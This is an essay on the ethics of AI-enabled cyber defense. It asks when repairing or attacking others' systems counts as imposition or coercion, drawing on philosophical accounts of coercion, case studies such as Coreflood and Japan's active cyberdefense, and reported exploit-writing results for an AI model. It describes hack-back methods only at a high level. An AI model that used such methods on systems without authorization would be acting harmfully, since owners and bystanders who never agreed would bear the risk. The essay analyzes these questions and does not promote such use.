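# Where AI-enabled defense ends and imposition on others begins

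## Three kinds of defensive act

AI-enabled defense is the use of AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in software, networks or physical infrastructure, and to stop attacks that exploit them. Most of this work happens on systems the defender owns, and hardly anyone objects to it. People start to object when it affects others who did not ask for it. A company can use the same AI model to repair its own servers, repair a customer's, or break into a stranger's, and may describe all three as defense.

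Own-system hardening means making systems one owns or runs harder to attack, without touching anyone else's. Defense of a consenting partner means protecting another party's systems at its request or with its informed agreement. Action on a non-consenting third party means entering, changing, disabling or attacking systems whose owner or state has not agreed. Most practical experience with these kinds of defense comes from cybersecurity, where defenders have argued for decades about whether to touch machines they do not own.

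AI makes the argument more pressing because the same capability serves both attack and defense, and it works fast and in bulk. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos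 can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model can turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit in hours instead of weeks, which leaves owners less time to install a fix. Defenders also now find flaws faster than they can be fixed, especially in systems that belong to others. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Of 530 that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, 75 had a patch. Businesses working on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model. The comparison is rough because the second count does not sort flaws by severity, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. Open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers, who work through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (private reporting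 of a flaw, with publication after a fix or a deadline). A defender who knows of thousands of unpatched flaws, and expects attackers to find them soon, has an obvious reason to fix a few without asking the systems' owners.

In AI safety, the question grew out of proposals for protecting the world against rogue AI. Some of these rely on a single all-powerful agent or on a pivotal act, a decisive action that removes a large share of the risk, often pictured as one developer stopping all other AI projects. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched an alternative in which many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, would design and run security measures in advance, so that a hostile AI agent could not take over even if somebody built one. In a 2018 talk of the same title, Drexler had argued that such systems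 could be "both benign and effective". The difficulty is that they would also work "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors". The plan includes continuing surveillance of what untrustworthy actors could physically do and, if the security measures are crude, stringent limits on their resources. Drexler expects good design to make the limits milder, but they would still bind people who never agreed to them.

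### What "defensive" can mean

Calling such measures defensive clarifies little, because the word may describe an act's motive, the tool used, where the work happens, or the effect.

Japan's "active cyberdefense" program, which started on 1 October 2026, has a defensive motive. Police and the Self-Defense Forces hack into servers when they detect signs of an attack and delete harmful programs there, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reports that senior government figures described this as making the first move and going on the attack, and compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. In Britain, "active cyber defence" means something much milder. *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, written by Whitehouse and Ellison for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes services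 that help organisations protect themselves. The services in NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* include Mail Check, which helps an organisation stop criminals from forging its email domain, and Protective DNS, which keeps users away from internet addresses with known malicious content.

In its broad sense, active cyber defense includes any defensive measure beyond passive protection, from decoys inside one's own network to operations on an attacker's servers. People rarely agree on how much the term covers. Hoffman (2018), in *The Future of Cyber Defense*, found that many security professionals use it for traps inside their own networks, while others use it as a euphemism for hacking back, in which a victim, or someone acting for it, enters or disrupts systems that it believes belong to the attacker. *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, a policy paper from interface, reports a suspicion that governments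 also use the term as a euphemism for hacking back, and recommends judging each measure on its own merits.

Place, like motive, can be an unreliable test of what kind of defensive act has occurred. *Active Cyber Defense*, a 2017 chapter by Denning and Strawser that applies ideas from air defense to computer networks, describes how Georgia dealt with a Russia-based hacker who had spent months stealing documents from its ministries. Georgian officials let the hacker infect one of their computers, on which they had left an archive titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement" with spyware inside. After the hacker stole the archive, the spyware switched on the hacker's webcam and searched the hacker's files. The officials had set the trap on a Georgian computer, but the spyware acted on someone else's. Denning and Strawser class the operation as a counterstrike, while allowing that the hacker was complicit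 in it. The tool is no better a test here, since spyware is an attacker's instrument and a defender was using it.

Effect is the most informative of the four senses, and the hardest to know beforehand. Denning and Strawser define active cyber defense by its effect on threats, which excludes retaliation because it mainly harms the source of a past attack and does not stop a current one. But an act that weakens a threat can also feed a security dilemma between states, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Drexler attributes this to the "offensive potential of nominally defensive systems", such as deterrent weapons. Drexler's remedy is defensive stability, a condition in which rivals are secure because defenses are strong and each can verify that the other's forces cannot attack successfully. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later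 summary of Drexler's essays, proposes using AI to build verifiably defensive systems on the scale this requires.

### Whose system, and who agreed

Denning and Strawser draw more useful distinctions, based on whose system an act touches and whether the owner agreed. A defense is internal if its effects stay inside the defender's own network and external otherwise. It is cooperative if the owner of each affected network knows and consents, and noncooperative otherwise. They compare cooperative defense to shooting down a missile in the airspace of an ally that has requested help, and noncooperative defense to shooting it down in the adversary's airspace.

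The airspace analogy includes only allies and adversaries, but non-consenting third parties are more varied. They include innocent bystanders, attackers and states, and a single computer can involve all of them. The bystanders may be victims of the same attack. The attackers have arguably given up part of their protection by attacking. States have a claim over what happens on their territory, no matter who owns the machine.

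Suppose a hospital's security team, working with an AI model, finds a flaw in the router that connects the hospital to the internet and installs a fix. The team changes only the hospital's equipment, with the hospital's agreement. If the fix crashes the router, the hospital's own staff and patients lose their connection. Consent is not quite complete, because nobody asked the patients, but owners generally have authority over their own networks, within the law and their contracts with users.

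A nearby clinic has the same router and asks for help. The team is now working on someone else's equipment with the owner's agreement, and a botched fix would cut off the clinic. The agreement has to be informed, because the clinic can weigh that risk only if the hospital explains it. The agreement also covers only the router, so if the team changes the clinic's patient database as well, it is acting without consent.

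Next the team notices hostile traffic from a router in a stranger's home. Criminals have infected it through the same flaw, and the team uses that flaw to get in, remove the infection and close the hole. (The FBI has done much the same to real routers, under court orders.) The owner did not agree to this, but did not agree to the infection either. Denning and Strawser, writing about a comparable operation, suggest that any user would prefer to have the malware stopped. That is a plausible guess about what the owner would say, but it is made without knowing what else depends on the router. If a medical monitor does, a failed repair could injure someone, and the household may never learn who caused the injury.

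Finally, the team traces the infection to a server abroad that sends commands to thousands of routers, and disables it. This affects the server, the hosting company's equipment and perhaps the websites of other customers on the same machine. Neither the owners nor the state where the server is located agreed to this. The criminals lose a tool, and few people will object to that. But most cyberattacks run through machines that the attackers have broken into, as Denning and Strawser point out, so the "attacker's server" may belong to another hospital. In that case, the mistake harms that hospital's patients. If the foreign government takes the operation for an attack by the first hospital's country, people with no connection to either hospital could also be harmed.

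The first repair made the first hospital's router safe from this flaw. Denning and Strawser argue that a victim can usually stop an attack by blocking traffic, removing malware and fixing flaws, so pure defense seldom requires hacking back. Repairing the stranger's router and disabling the foreign server protect other people, or protect the hospital from other kinds of attack later, and must be justified on those grounds.

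A human team would have time to think between these steps, but an automated system might run through them in seconds and then repair every infected router it could reach. Denning and Strawser accept automation where attacks move too fast for people to respond. But where automation carries too great a risk of impermissible harm, they think the defender should forgo it, even if the defense then fails.

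### Imposition, coercion and permission

The stranger with the router suffers an imposition, which is any cost, risk or change that someone puts on another without consent. Coercion is narrower and means getting someone to act, or leaving them no choice, by force or by a threat to make them worse off than a stated baseline (the situation used for comparison). By this definition, silently repairing the router in a way the owner can undo is an imposition but not coercion. Locking the owner out of the router's settings would be coercive because it would leave them no choice. A message that the router will lose its connection unless the owner updates it by Friday is harder to classify, because the internet provider may have had the right to disconnect infected equipment anyway, and philosophers disagree about how to set the baseline in such cases. Disabling the criminals' server is coercive because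 it uses force, but it may still be justified.

Defenders can also impose on people without entering their systems. Denning and Strawser imagine a group of network owners who agree to block an address that sends both hostile and legitimate traffic. Every network in the group has consented, but the block still harms the legitimate senders. Even private reporting, one of the gentlest forms of defense, creates work for others. When Anthropic reported flaws to open-source maintainers, some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

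The clinic's request is permission from the party defended. It covers much of what the defender might do to the clinic's router but nothing done to anyone else's, because the clinic cannot consent for the stranger or for a foreign state. Outside authorization is permission from someone other than the defender and the party defended, such as a court, a legislature, an affected state or an international body.

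A defender can have outside authorization, such as a court order, without any owner's consent. In April 2011 US authorities moved against Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords and money. As Denning and Strawser recount, a federal court let a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, replace the criminals' command servers with its own, which sent the malware a stop command each time an infected machine made contact. The authorities left removal of the malware to the owners, partly for fear of damaging the machines. Denning and Strawser class the stop command as noncooperative and the removal as cooperative.

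The timing and source of authorization also matter. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, written before Japan's program began, describes an independent body that must "approve or review" relevant actions. Tuoi Tre News reports that the oversight committee assesses whether the government's actions were appropriate. A review after a mistaken break-in can find fault with it but can't prevent it, as prior approval could. In either case the committee is Japanese, and if the server is in another country, neither its owner nor that country's government has had a say.

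## When a defensive act counts as coercion

A government that disables a foreign server has used force, and if coercion includes force, the act is coercive. Many philosophers think coercion doesn't include force. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats and requires the victim to act. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) dealt only with threats, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, most later writers have done the same. On their view, a defender who wrecks a rival's computers without making a threat has not coerced anyone, though the rival may have other complaints.

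### Threats, offers and baselines

As *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, sets out Nozick's analysis, one party coerces another into not doing something if and only if seven conditions hold:

1. The coercer knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if the target does the thing.
2. The consequence makes doing it substantially less attractive to the target.
3. Part of the coercer's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes doing the thing worse for the target.
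4. The target does not do it.
5. Part of the target's reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. The target knows that the coercer has made the threat.
7. The consequence would leave the target worse off for having done the thing.

Suppose an AI company threatens to knock a rival's new system offline if the rival connects it to the internet, and the rival believes the threat and leaves the system disconnected. All seven conditions hold. If the rival connects the system anyway, the fourth condition fails and the company has only attempted coercion. If the company attacks without warning, it has made no threat, so it has not coerced the rival in Nozick's sense.

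The third condition separates threats from warnings. The handout's example is an employer who announces that the business will close if the staff vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open but commits to closing to sway the vote, and a warning if the employer would close anyway and only wants the staff to know. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. The last condition comes from an example in which a listener says they will turn off their hearing aid if the speaker says another word. The speaker may well stop talking, but Nozick does not count this as coercion, because talking to someone who can't hear is no worse than silence.

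The same words can make a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a robber and a drug company selling a cure could both propose "your money or your life". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline, and an offer if it would not. Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which could mean either what usually happens or what morality requires.

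In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats an enslaved man every day proposes to skip a beating if the man performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do, and most people would see it as a threat. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant favor as well. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but perhaps not compared with what the dealer ought to do, since morality might require the dealer to supply nothing. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

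Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, illustrates a problem with that rule by repeating Harry Frankfurt's point about a merchant who raises prices. Customers would prefer the old price, but if they can buy elsewhere, the new one is merely unattractive. Zimmerman thinks the relevant comparison is often with what the recipient could have done if nobody had made the proposal. Michael Gorr instead proposed that the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that an electricity company would then coerce its customers by cutting off those who don't pay, since they would prefer free electricity.

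A message telling a household to update its router by Friday or lose its connection is similarly hard to classify. Under Nozick's rule it is a threat, because the household normally has a connection and would prefer to keep it on the old terms. But if the contract lets the provider disconnect infected equipment, the household loses nothing that the provider owes it. And if the provider disconnects all infected routers to protect its other customers, rather than to pressure the owners, the message is closer to a warning.

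### Wrongful proposals and the power to enforce

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) combines a moral baseline with a second test. A proposal is coercive only if the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and the recipient has no reasonable alternative to giving in. The second test excludes wrongful but trivial threats. Its result also depends on what the coercer demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable alternative to signing a contract, but refusing to commit murder would still be reasonable. On this view, a provider with a right to disconnect the router has not coerced its owner, however badly the owner needs the internet.

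Offers of rescue are harder to classify. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, discusses a passer-by who will save a drowning person for $10,000. The swimmer would otherwise die, so the proposal is an offer to make them better off. But if the passer-by has a duty to help for free, it is also a threat to leave the swimmer worse off than morality allows. A company that demanded a huge fee to repair a hospital's software during an attack would raise the same question. Wertheimer thought that such cases have no single right answer, and that what counts as coercion depends on why someone is claiming it, such as to void a contract or excuse a crime.

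Both philosophers ask how a proposal changes the victim's situation, whereas Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, starts from the coercer's power. On this older approach, coercers create or exploit a large difference in power to constrain what others can do, either by disabling them directly or by threatening to. The standard examples are killing, injuring and imprisoning, and Anderson adds other ways of preventing a wide range of someone's actions, such as taking away food, shelter or tools. An act can count as coercion even if the victim does not give in and the coercer does nothing wrong.

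Anderson also explains why some threats have no coercive power. In one example, Smith threatens to smash Jones's car unless Jones pays $50. If Jones could easily lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or rely on the police, Anderson sees no reason to say that Smith coerced Jones into paying. A good defense can therefore protect people from coercion as well as from attack.

### Six defensive acts

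Nozick, Wertheimer and Anderson wrote about robbers, employers and police, so applying their tests to computer networks takes some interpretation. It helps to separate four ways a defense can affect other people. The defender may interfere with them directly, by entering or disabling what they own; make a conditional threat; withdraw something they depend on, such as a connection or a service; or leave them with a burden or risk they did not choose, perhaps unintentionally. Direct interference is coercive only if coercion includes force, and whether withdrawal is coercive usually depends on the baseline. An unchosen burden or risk is an imposition but not coercion on any of the three accounts, because all three require an attempt to control what another person does.

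| Act | How it bears on others | Nozick | Wertheimer | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing one's own server | At most an unchosen cost or risk | No | No | No |
| Refusing all traffic from a network | Withdrawal | Only with a demand that the network obeys | Only with a demand, and if the defender owes it a connection | Only if the defender controls access to something crucial |
| Cutting off a partner unless it accepts new rules | Threat of withdrawal | Yes, if the partner gives in | Only if the cutoff would wrong the partner and it has no reasonable alternative | Only if the partner cannot get something crucial elsewhere |
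| Publishing a flaw after a deadline | Threat or warning, plus a risk to users | Depends on why the finder would publish | Usually not | Usually not |
| Altering a stranger's router for its benefit | Direct interference | No | No, but it may violate the owner's rights | No, unless it seriously restricts the owner |
| Disabling a rival's data center | Direct interference | Not without a demand | Not without a demand | Probably |

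Securing a server is clearly not coercion. Attackers may move on to someone with weaker defenses, who then bears a risk they did not choose, but the defender has made no demands and restricted nobody.

Refusing a spammer's traffic is like turning off a hearing aid, because it leaves the spammer no worse off than if they had never sent the spam. Blocking the spammer's whole network also stops messages from other users that the recipient would have read. If the defender threatens to block the network unless its operator expels the spammers, it is using those users as leverage, and the threat could meet all of Nozick's conditions for coercion. Under Wertheimer's test, the threat would be coercive only if the defender owed the network a connection, and most private networks don't owe strangers one. For Anderson, the defender's size matters more. A small company that blocks a network causes an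 inconvenience, but if a few companies that carry most of the world's email acted together, they could shut the network's users out of much of ordinary life. Anderson makes a similar point about banks, whose power over people grows when a few institutions control access to credit and payments.

Political philosophers have debated a related question about national borders. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Thomas Nagel's view that a state need not justify its immigration rules to the people it keeps out, as long as it respects their basic human rights. Arash Abizadeh objects on democratic grounds to coercing outsiders in this way. The comparison with network traffic is imperfect because border guards can use physical force on people, while a firewall only discards data. Still, anyone who thinks a border coerces the people outside it will find it harder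 to dismiss complaints from people whose network is blocked.

Accounts of coercion disagree most clearly about threats to cut off a partner. Suppose a company lets a partner use its AI model to find flaws in the partner's software, then says it will end access unless the partner accepts new security rules. The partner already had access and wants to keep it, so this is a threat by Nozick's preferred baseline. If the contract lets the company leave at any time, Wertheimer's first test is not met, and on his account the company has only changed its terms. Zimmerman offers a counterexample to that sort of answer, taken from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and the demand may be just, but Zimmerman still calls the threat coercive.

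If the partner can switch to an equally good model, Anderson would probably see only commercial pressure. If it cannot switch, and attackers have models of their own, losing access could threaten its ability to operate at all. The case for calling this coercion is stronger if the company helped create the dependence. Zimmerman compares an employer who offers starvation wages on an island with one who also stops the islanders from building boats to leave. A company that required its partner to give up other suppliers, then changed the rules, would be more like the second employer.

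Whether publishing a flaw after a deadline counts as coercion depends heavily on the finder's motives. A finder who publishes every flaw after a fixed period so that users can protect themselves is warning the software's maintainer, while one who brings publication forward to punish a slow maintainer is threatening them. Many finders have mixed motives, like the employer in the disputed case. They would publish anyway, but they also hope the deadline will hurry the maintainer.

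Under Wertheimer's test, a finder who has a right to publish can usually threaten to do so without coercing anyone. But blackmailers also threaten to reveal things they may have a right to reveal. Kiener reports that some philosophers therefore call a threat illegitimate if the threatened act has no proper connection to the demand. A demand for a fix is connected to the threat to publish, because the fix removes much of the danger of publishing, but a demand for payment is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Stephen White objects to conditional threats for a different reason, that they make the target responsible for preventing what the threatener would do. This objection fits the case of a volunteer maintainer who suddenly has to protect thousands of users before a date someone else has chosen.

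In Anderson's discussion of kidnapping, a kidnapper has power over a hostage but makes the demand to someone else, who is coerced only if they have a duty to protect the hostage. The users of flawed software are a little like hostages, and the maintainer may feel responsible for them, but the person who finds the flaw doesn't control them. Publishing it makes it easier for criminals to attack users but also lets users defend themselves. The resemblance is therefore too weak to make ordinary disclosure coercive.

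Repairing a stranger's router involves no proposal to the owner, so neither Nozick's conditions nor Wertheimer's tests apply. Anderson's account covers direct constraint, but a repair that the owner can undo hardly restricts what they can do. If the defender also locked the owner out of the settings, Anderson would ask how much else the lockout prevents the owner from doing. The repair may violate the owner's rights even if it coerces nobody. The benefit to the owner is a weak excuse, at least for anyone who accepts John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good does not justify compelling them. But Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others, which an infected router causes when it attacks a hospital.

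Disabling the data center is the most aggressive of the six acts, but without a demand it is not coercion under Nozick's or Wertheimer's account. Adding "and we will do it again unless you stop" could make it coercion under both. Anderson's approach handles the act without a demand better. Anderson defines force as something done to a human body, which excludes hacking, but extends the standard cases to include depriving a rival of the tools it needs. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites as an example of the older tradition, counted the destruction of property among coercive acts.

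There is good reason to count force as coercion when deciding whether a defender needs permission. Otherwise, a defender could avoid the charge by attacking first and making no demands.

### Does a perfect shield wrong a rival?

A defense might stop every attack a rival could launch, by missile or by computer, and touch nothing outside its owner's territory. The rival could no longer threaten the owner, but none of the three accounts would count the defense as coercive. The owner has proposed nothing, and Anderson distinguishes between blocking attacks and disabling an attacker. Anderson borrows William Edmundson's example of a "98-pound weakling" who builds up enough muscle that the local bully leaves him alone, and does not think the weakling has necessarily coerced the bully. But people can wrong others without coercing them, so the rival might still have a complaint.

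The main argument against the complaint is that nobody has a right to hold others at risk. When Jones puts the car in the garage, Smith loses all leverage over Jones, but Jones has done nothing wrong, because Jones never had a duty to leave the car where Smith could smash it. Similarly, the rival whose missiles are now useless is worse off than it was last year, but it has lost nothing it was entitled to keep. If it had a right to its power to threaten, the owner of the defense would have a duty to stay vulnerable, which is hard to believe.

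A rival might answer that it kept its missiles only to deter an attack. Some philosophers think such threats can be permissible. The older Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Gregory Kavka's "paradox of deterrence", in which threatening to use nuclear weapons may be morally proper even though using them would arguably be immoral. If Kavka is right, the rival did nothing wrong by making the threat, but it doesn't follow that anyone had to remain exposed to it, just as a shopkeeper may compete for customers without having a right that they stay.

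The rival's better complaint is that the shield's owner can now make demands and carry out its threats with little fear of retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an idea of freedom, associated with Philip Pettit, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere whenever it chooses, even if it rarely does. The rival's citizens would be unfree in this sense. Most of them never threatened anyone, and they have lost whatever protection their government's missiles gave them.

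This complaint depends on the owner of the shield also having weapons, because he can't dominate anyone without a means of attack. The weakling can also use the muscles that deter the bully to hit people, which makes his example less reassuring than it first appears. AI models like Mythos Preview raise the same problem, since a state that could use them to fix every vulnerability in its own networks could probably also use them to find many in its rival's.

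The owner of a shield could promise not to attack. Anderson writes that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals as long as he gives meaningful assurances that he won't use his strength. A state that fears for its survival will want more than a promise, such as the verification that Drexler's defensive stability requires. The owner could also share the shield. If it keeps its weapons and shares nothing, it exposes the rival to serious risk, which is why missile defenses can feed a security dilemma. Taking away the rival's power to threaten is not wrong in itself, and any wrong comes from what the owner can still do to the rival.

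### The charge of circularity

The argument for the shield used what the rival was entitled to as a moral baseline. Critics object that such baselines make the test for coercion circular. A defender might say that cutting off a partner was permissible because it was not coercive, and that it was not coercive because the defender had the right to do it. Since each claim assumes the other, this reasoning gives the partner no reason to accept either.

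*Legal and Extra Legal Voluntariness* defends a two-part test based on the law of duress. An agreement is involuntary if one party in fact compels the other to agree and it is wrong to do so. The compulsion cannot be the only thing that makes the proposal wrongful. In the partner's case, there must be a separate wrong, such as a broken contract, a broken promise or a lie about how long access would last. Under this test, the cutoff was coercive if the defender committed such a wrong and the partner had no reasonable alternative. Without a separate wrong, the cutoff was not coercive, even if the partner had no reasonable alternative.

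The reply removes the circularity but does not answer Zimmerman's main objection. If we must settle who has which rights before we can identify coercion, calling an act coercive cannot help us settle those rights. Zimmerman thinks this also gets the explanation backwards. In his view, coercion is normally wrong because it takes away freedom by forcing people out of a situation in which they strongly want to remain, and we can often see that happening before we know who is in the right. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". On a moralized view, the order is not coercive if it is legitimate. Those who reject such views consider it as coercive as a robber's threat, but would say the coercion is justified.

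This matters for AI-enabled defense because the parties often disagree about their rights. A state that believes its rival is about to build a dangerous AI system may conclude that the rival has no right to continue. Under a moral baseline, the state could then threaten the rival's data centers without considering the threat coercive, while the rival, believing it has a right to continue, would consider it coercive. An account like Anderson's lets both agree that the threat is coercive and argue about whether the danger justifies it.

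Moral baselines are still useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether a partner that signed new rules under pressure should have to follow them. But anyone who uses one should say so, and should also say how the act compares with what would otherwise have happened. The company that cut off its partner's AI model could then admit that doing so left the partner worse off than the day before, and still argue that the partner had no right to keep the model.

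## Moral arguments about whose permission a defender needs

A company that secures its own servers doesn't ask its neighbors first, and few people think it should. The argument for letting it go ahead runs roughly as follows:

1. People may protect themselves against wrongful attack without asking anyone.
2. People may change what they own without asking anyone.
3. If an act of self-protection changes only what the defender owns and puts no serious risk on others, nobody else has grounds to forbid it.
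4. Securing one's own systems changes only what one owns and puts no serious risk on others.
5. So nobody needs outside permission to secure their own systems.

Most people accept steps 1 to 3, with exceptions such as building codes. Step 4 is a factual claim, and it fails as the defender acts on systems further from its own. It holds when a hospital repairs its own router. When the hospital repairs a clinic's router, it changes something it doesn't own, but the clinic could have made the repair itself and asked the hospital to do it instead. Libertarianism.org's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a guide to Robert Nozick's book of that name, explains that people with a right to defend themselves may authorize others to do so on their behalf. Nobody has given the hospital such authority over a stranger's infected router or the foreign server that controls it, and a mistake with either could hurt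 people who had no say in the decision.

Step 4 can also fail when a defender touches only its own equipment. For example, a company might escape a flood of hostile traffic by diverting it onto a neighbor's network.

Defending only one's own systems can also be morally objectionable. Denning and Strawser argue that a defender who doesn't share what it learns about a threat leaves others exposed to harm they could have avoided. They compare this to a missile defense that protects military bases but not cities. Even so, they would not expect the system to cover other countries' airspace without an agreement. A defender may well have a duty to warn others, but that duty doesn't give it a right to enter their routers.

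### How much risk is too much

Step 3 mentions "serious" risk, which nobody has found a good way to define. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) considers a rule that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to them (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches some fixed value. But if stealing a penny violates someone's rights, as believers in natural rights usually hold, that value can be no more than a penny's worth of harm. The rule would then forbid almost any act with a small chance of killing someone, including driving.

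Small risks also add up. If an automated repair breaks one router in 10,000, each owner faces little risk, but an AI system that repairs two million routers will break about 200. Nozick worried that when many people each impose one small risk on others, nobody is responsible for the total. A defender whose system imposes all of the risks can't use that excuse.

Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates whoever is harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Paying everyone exposed is the fairest but may cost too much to administer. Paying only those harmed is more practical, but it works only if the victims can find out who owes them money, so a defender that repairs routers secretly can't rely on it. Money also can't compensate someone who dies because a repair disconnected a medical monitor.

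Whether payment is enough depends on the kind of claim the owner has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes claims under a "property rule", which others may override only with the owner's consent, from claims under a "liability rule", which others may override if they pay. Nozick treats rights mostly as liability-rule claims in his chapter on risk, but elsewhere in the book they look much more like property-rule claims, and he concedes that a system of crossing boundaries and paying afterwards uses people as means. If the router's owner has a liability-rule claim, the defender needs a way to pay for damage. If the owner has a property-rule claim, the defender needs the owner's agreement or a very strong reason to act without it.

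The best argument for acting without the owners' agreement is that asking them would be impractical. Finding two million owners might cost more than compensating the few whose routers break. Nozick sees the appeal of this argument but doesn't think efficiency can justify overriding people's rights for a marginal benefit. Requiring the benefit to be "great enough" helps little unless society has some way to decide when it is. A court or regulator can decide that, which is one reason for a defender who can't ask the owners to go to one.

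### Judging one's own case

Another reason is bias. John Locke thought that people without a government would be entitled to enforce their own rights, but that they would favor themselves when judging their own disputes, which would lead to further conflict. A hospital that traces an attack to a foreign server is in a similar position. It decides who is guilty, how sure it needs to be and how much damage is fair while under pressure to restore its own systems.

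Nozick imagines a territory where nearly everyone pays the same agency for protection. A few "independents" enforce their own rights, sometimes against the agency's clients. The clients could ban independents from their land, but that wouldn't stop an independent who can strike from outside it, as anyone can over the internet. The agency could also let independents act and punish only those who turn out to be wrong, but an innocent client might be dead by then.

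The agency therefore has a case for stopping an independent until the agency has checked whether its client did anything wrong. Nozick considers two grounds for a ban. People may know that the independent's method of establishing guilt is too risky (his example is reading tea leaves), or they may not know that it is safe. The second ground matters more for AI-enabled defense. An automated system might identify attackers very accurately, but the owner of a server it is about to disable has no way to know that.

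Nozick was writing about punishment and the recovery of damages, which can wait, but blocking an attack in progress often can't. To block it, the victim needs to know only that the traffic is hostile, not who sent it. Locke's worry is therefore a weak objection to blocking and a much stronger one to breaking into a suspected attacker's machine.

A ban burdens the people it restricts. Nozick's example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive because of the risk to others. The epileptic might never have hurt anyone, but has to pay for taxis so that other people can feel safer. Nozick concludes that people who forbid an act that only might cause harm must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. They owe nothing to someone who wanted to play Russian roulette on a neighbor, or to a manufacturer that loses only its most profitable process.

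Nozick argues that people may have the right to forbid something only on condition that they compensate those they restrict. This is his reply to the objection that people either have a right to forbid something and owe nothing for doing so, or have no such right and should stop. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains how he applies this to the state. He thinks private enforcement exposes others to open conflict, or at least to the fear of it, so banning it is morally necessary but requires compensation. An agency that maintains a monopoly on force must therefore protect everyone in its territory, and this protection compensates those who would rather have protected themselves.

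The same reasoning suggests that a government that forbids victims of cyberattacks to hack back owes them some help. How much help it owes depends on how much the ban harms them. If Denning and Strawser are right that victims seldom need to hack back, the ban does them little harm. It does more harm if attackers with AI models can exploit new flaws before anyone can fix them. The government should then do more to protect victims, but that doesn't mean it should lift the ban, because victims are no better at judging their own cases than before.

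Nozick's argument also limits who can give permission. Anarchists ask what right a private enforcer violates that the state doesn't violate by doing the same thing. The best answer is that the state determines guilt more reliably and impartially. A court can do this if it hears evidence from someone other than the defender, but an agency that approves its own operations can't, whatever its legal status. No dominant agency stands above governments, so a state that disables a server abroad resembles one of Nozick's independents, even if its own courts approved the operation.

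### Whether the people defended must agree

Someone under attack may not want another person to defend them. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, argues that defending others is justified only if they do not validly refuse. Parry does not require consent, because that would rule out protecting someone who is asleep or unconscious.

In Parry's first case, an attacker is sawing through the cable of an elevator with one passenger inside. A rescuer could shoot the attacker, but the passenger is committed to nonviolence and refuses to be saved this way. Many people think the rescuer should not shoot. Parry explains this by arguing that people control whether others may use their own good as a reason for acting. Once the passenger refuses, the rescuer can no longer justify killing the attacker on the grounds that it would save the passenger's life.

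The second case has five passengers, four of whom refuse defense. Most people think the rescuer may now shoot, so a majority can't veto the defense of a minority. Some philosophers conclude that refusals hardly matter in groups, since someone will almost always want help. Parry disagrees, and gives a variant in which the rescuer has only a grenade, which would kill a bystander as well as the attacker. Saving five people might justify killing the bystander, but because four have refused, only the fifth person's rescue counts, and saving one person does not justify killing another. Parry's test is whether the defense would still be proportionate if the people who refused did not exist.

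The test also applies fairly well to computer networks. Suppose criminals are attacking five clinics through a hosting company's machine, and disabling the machine would also shut down a small firm's ordering system. If four of the clinics refuse help, the defender may weigh only the fifth clinic's benefit against the firm's loss.

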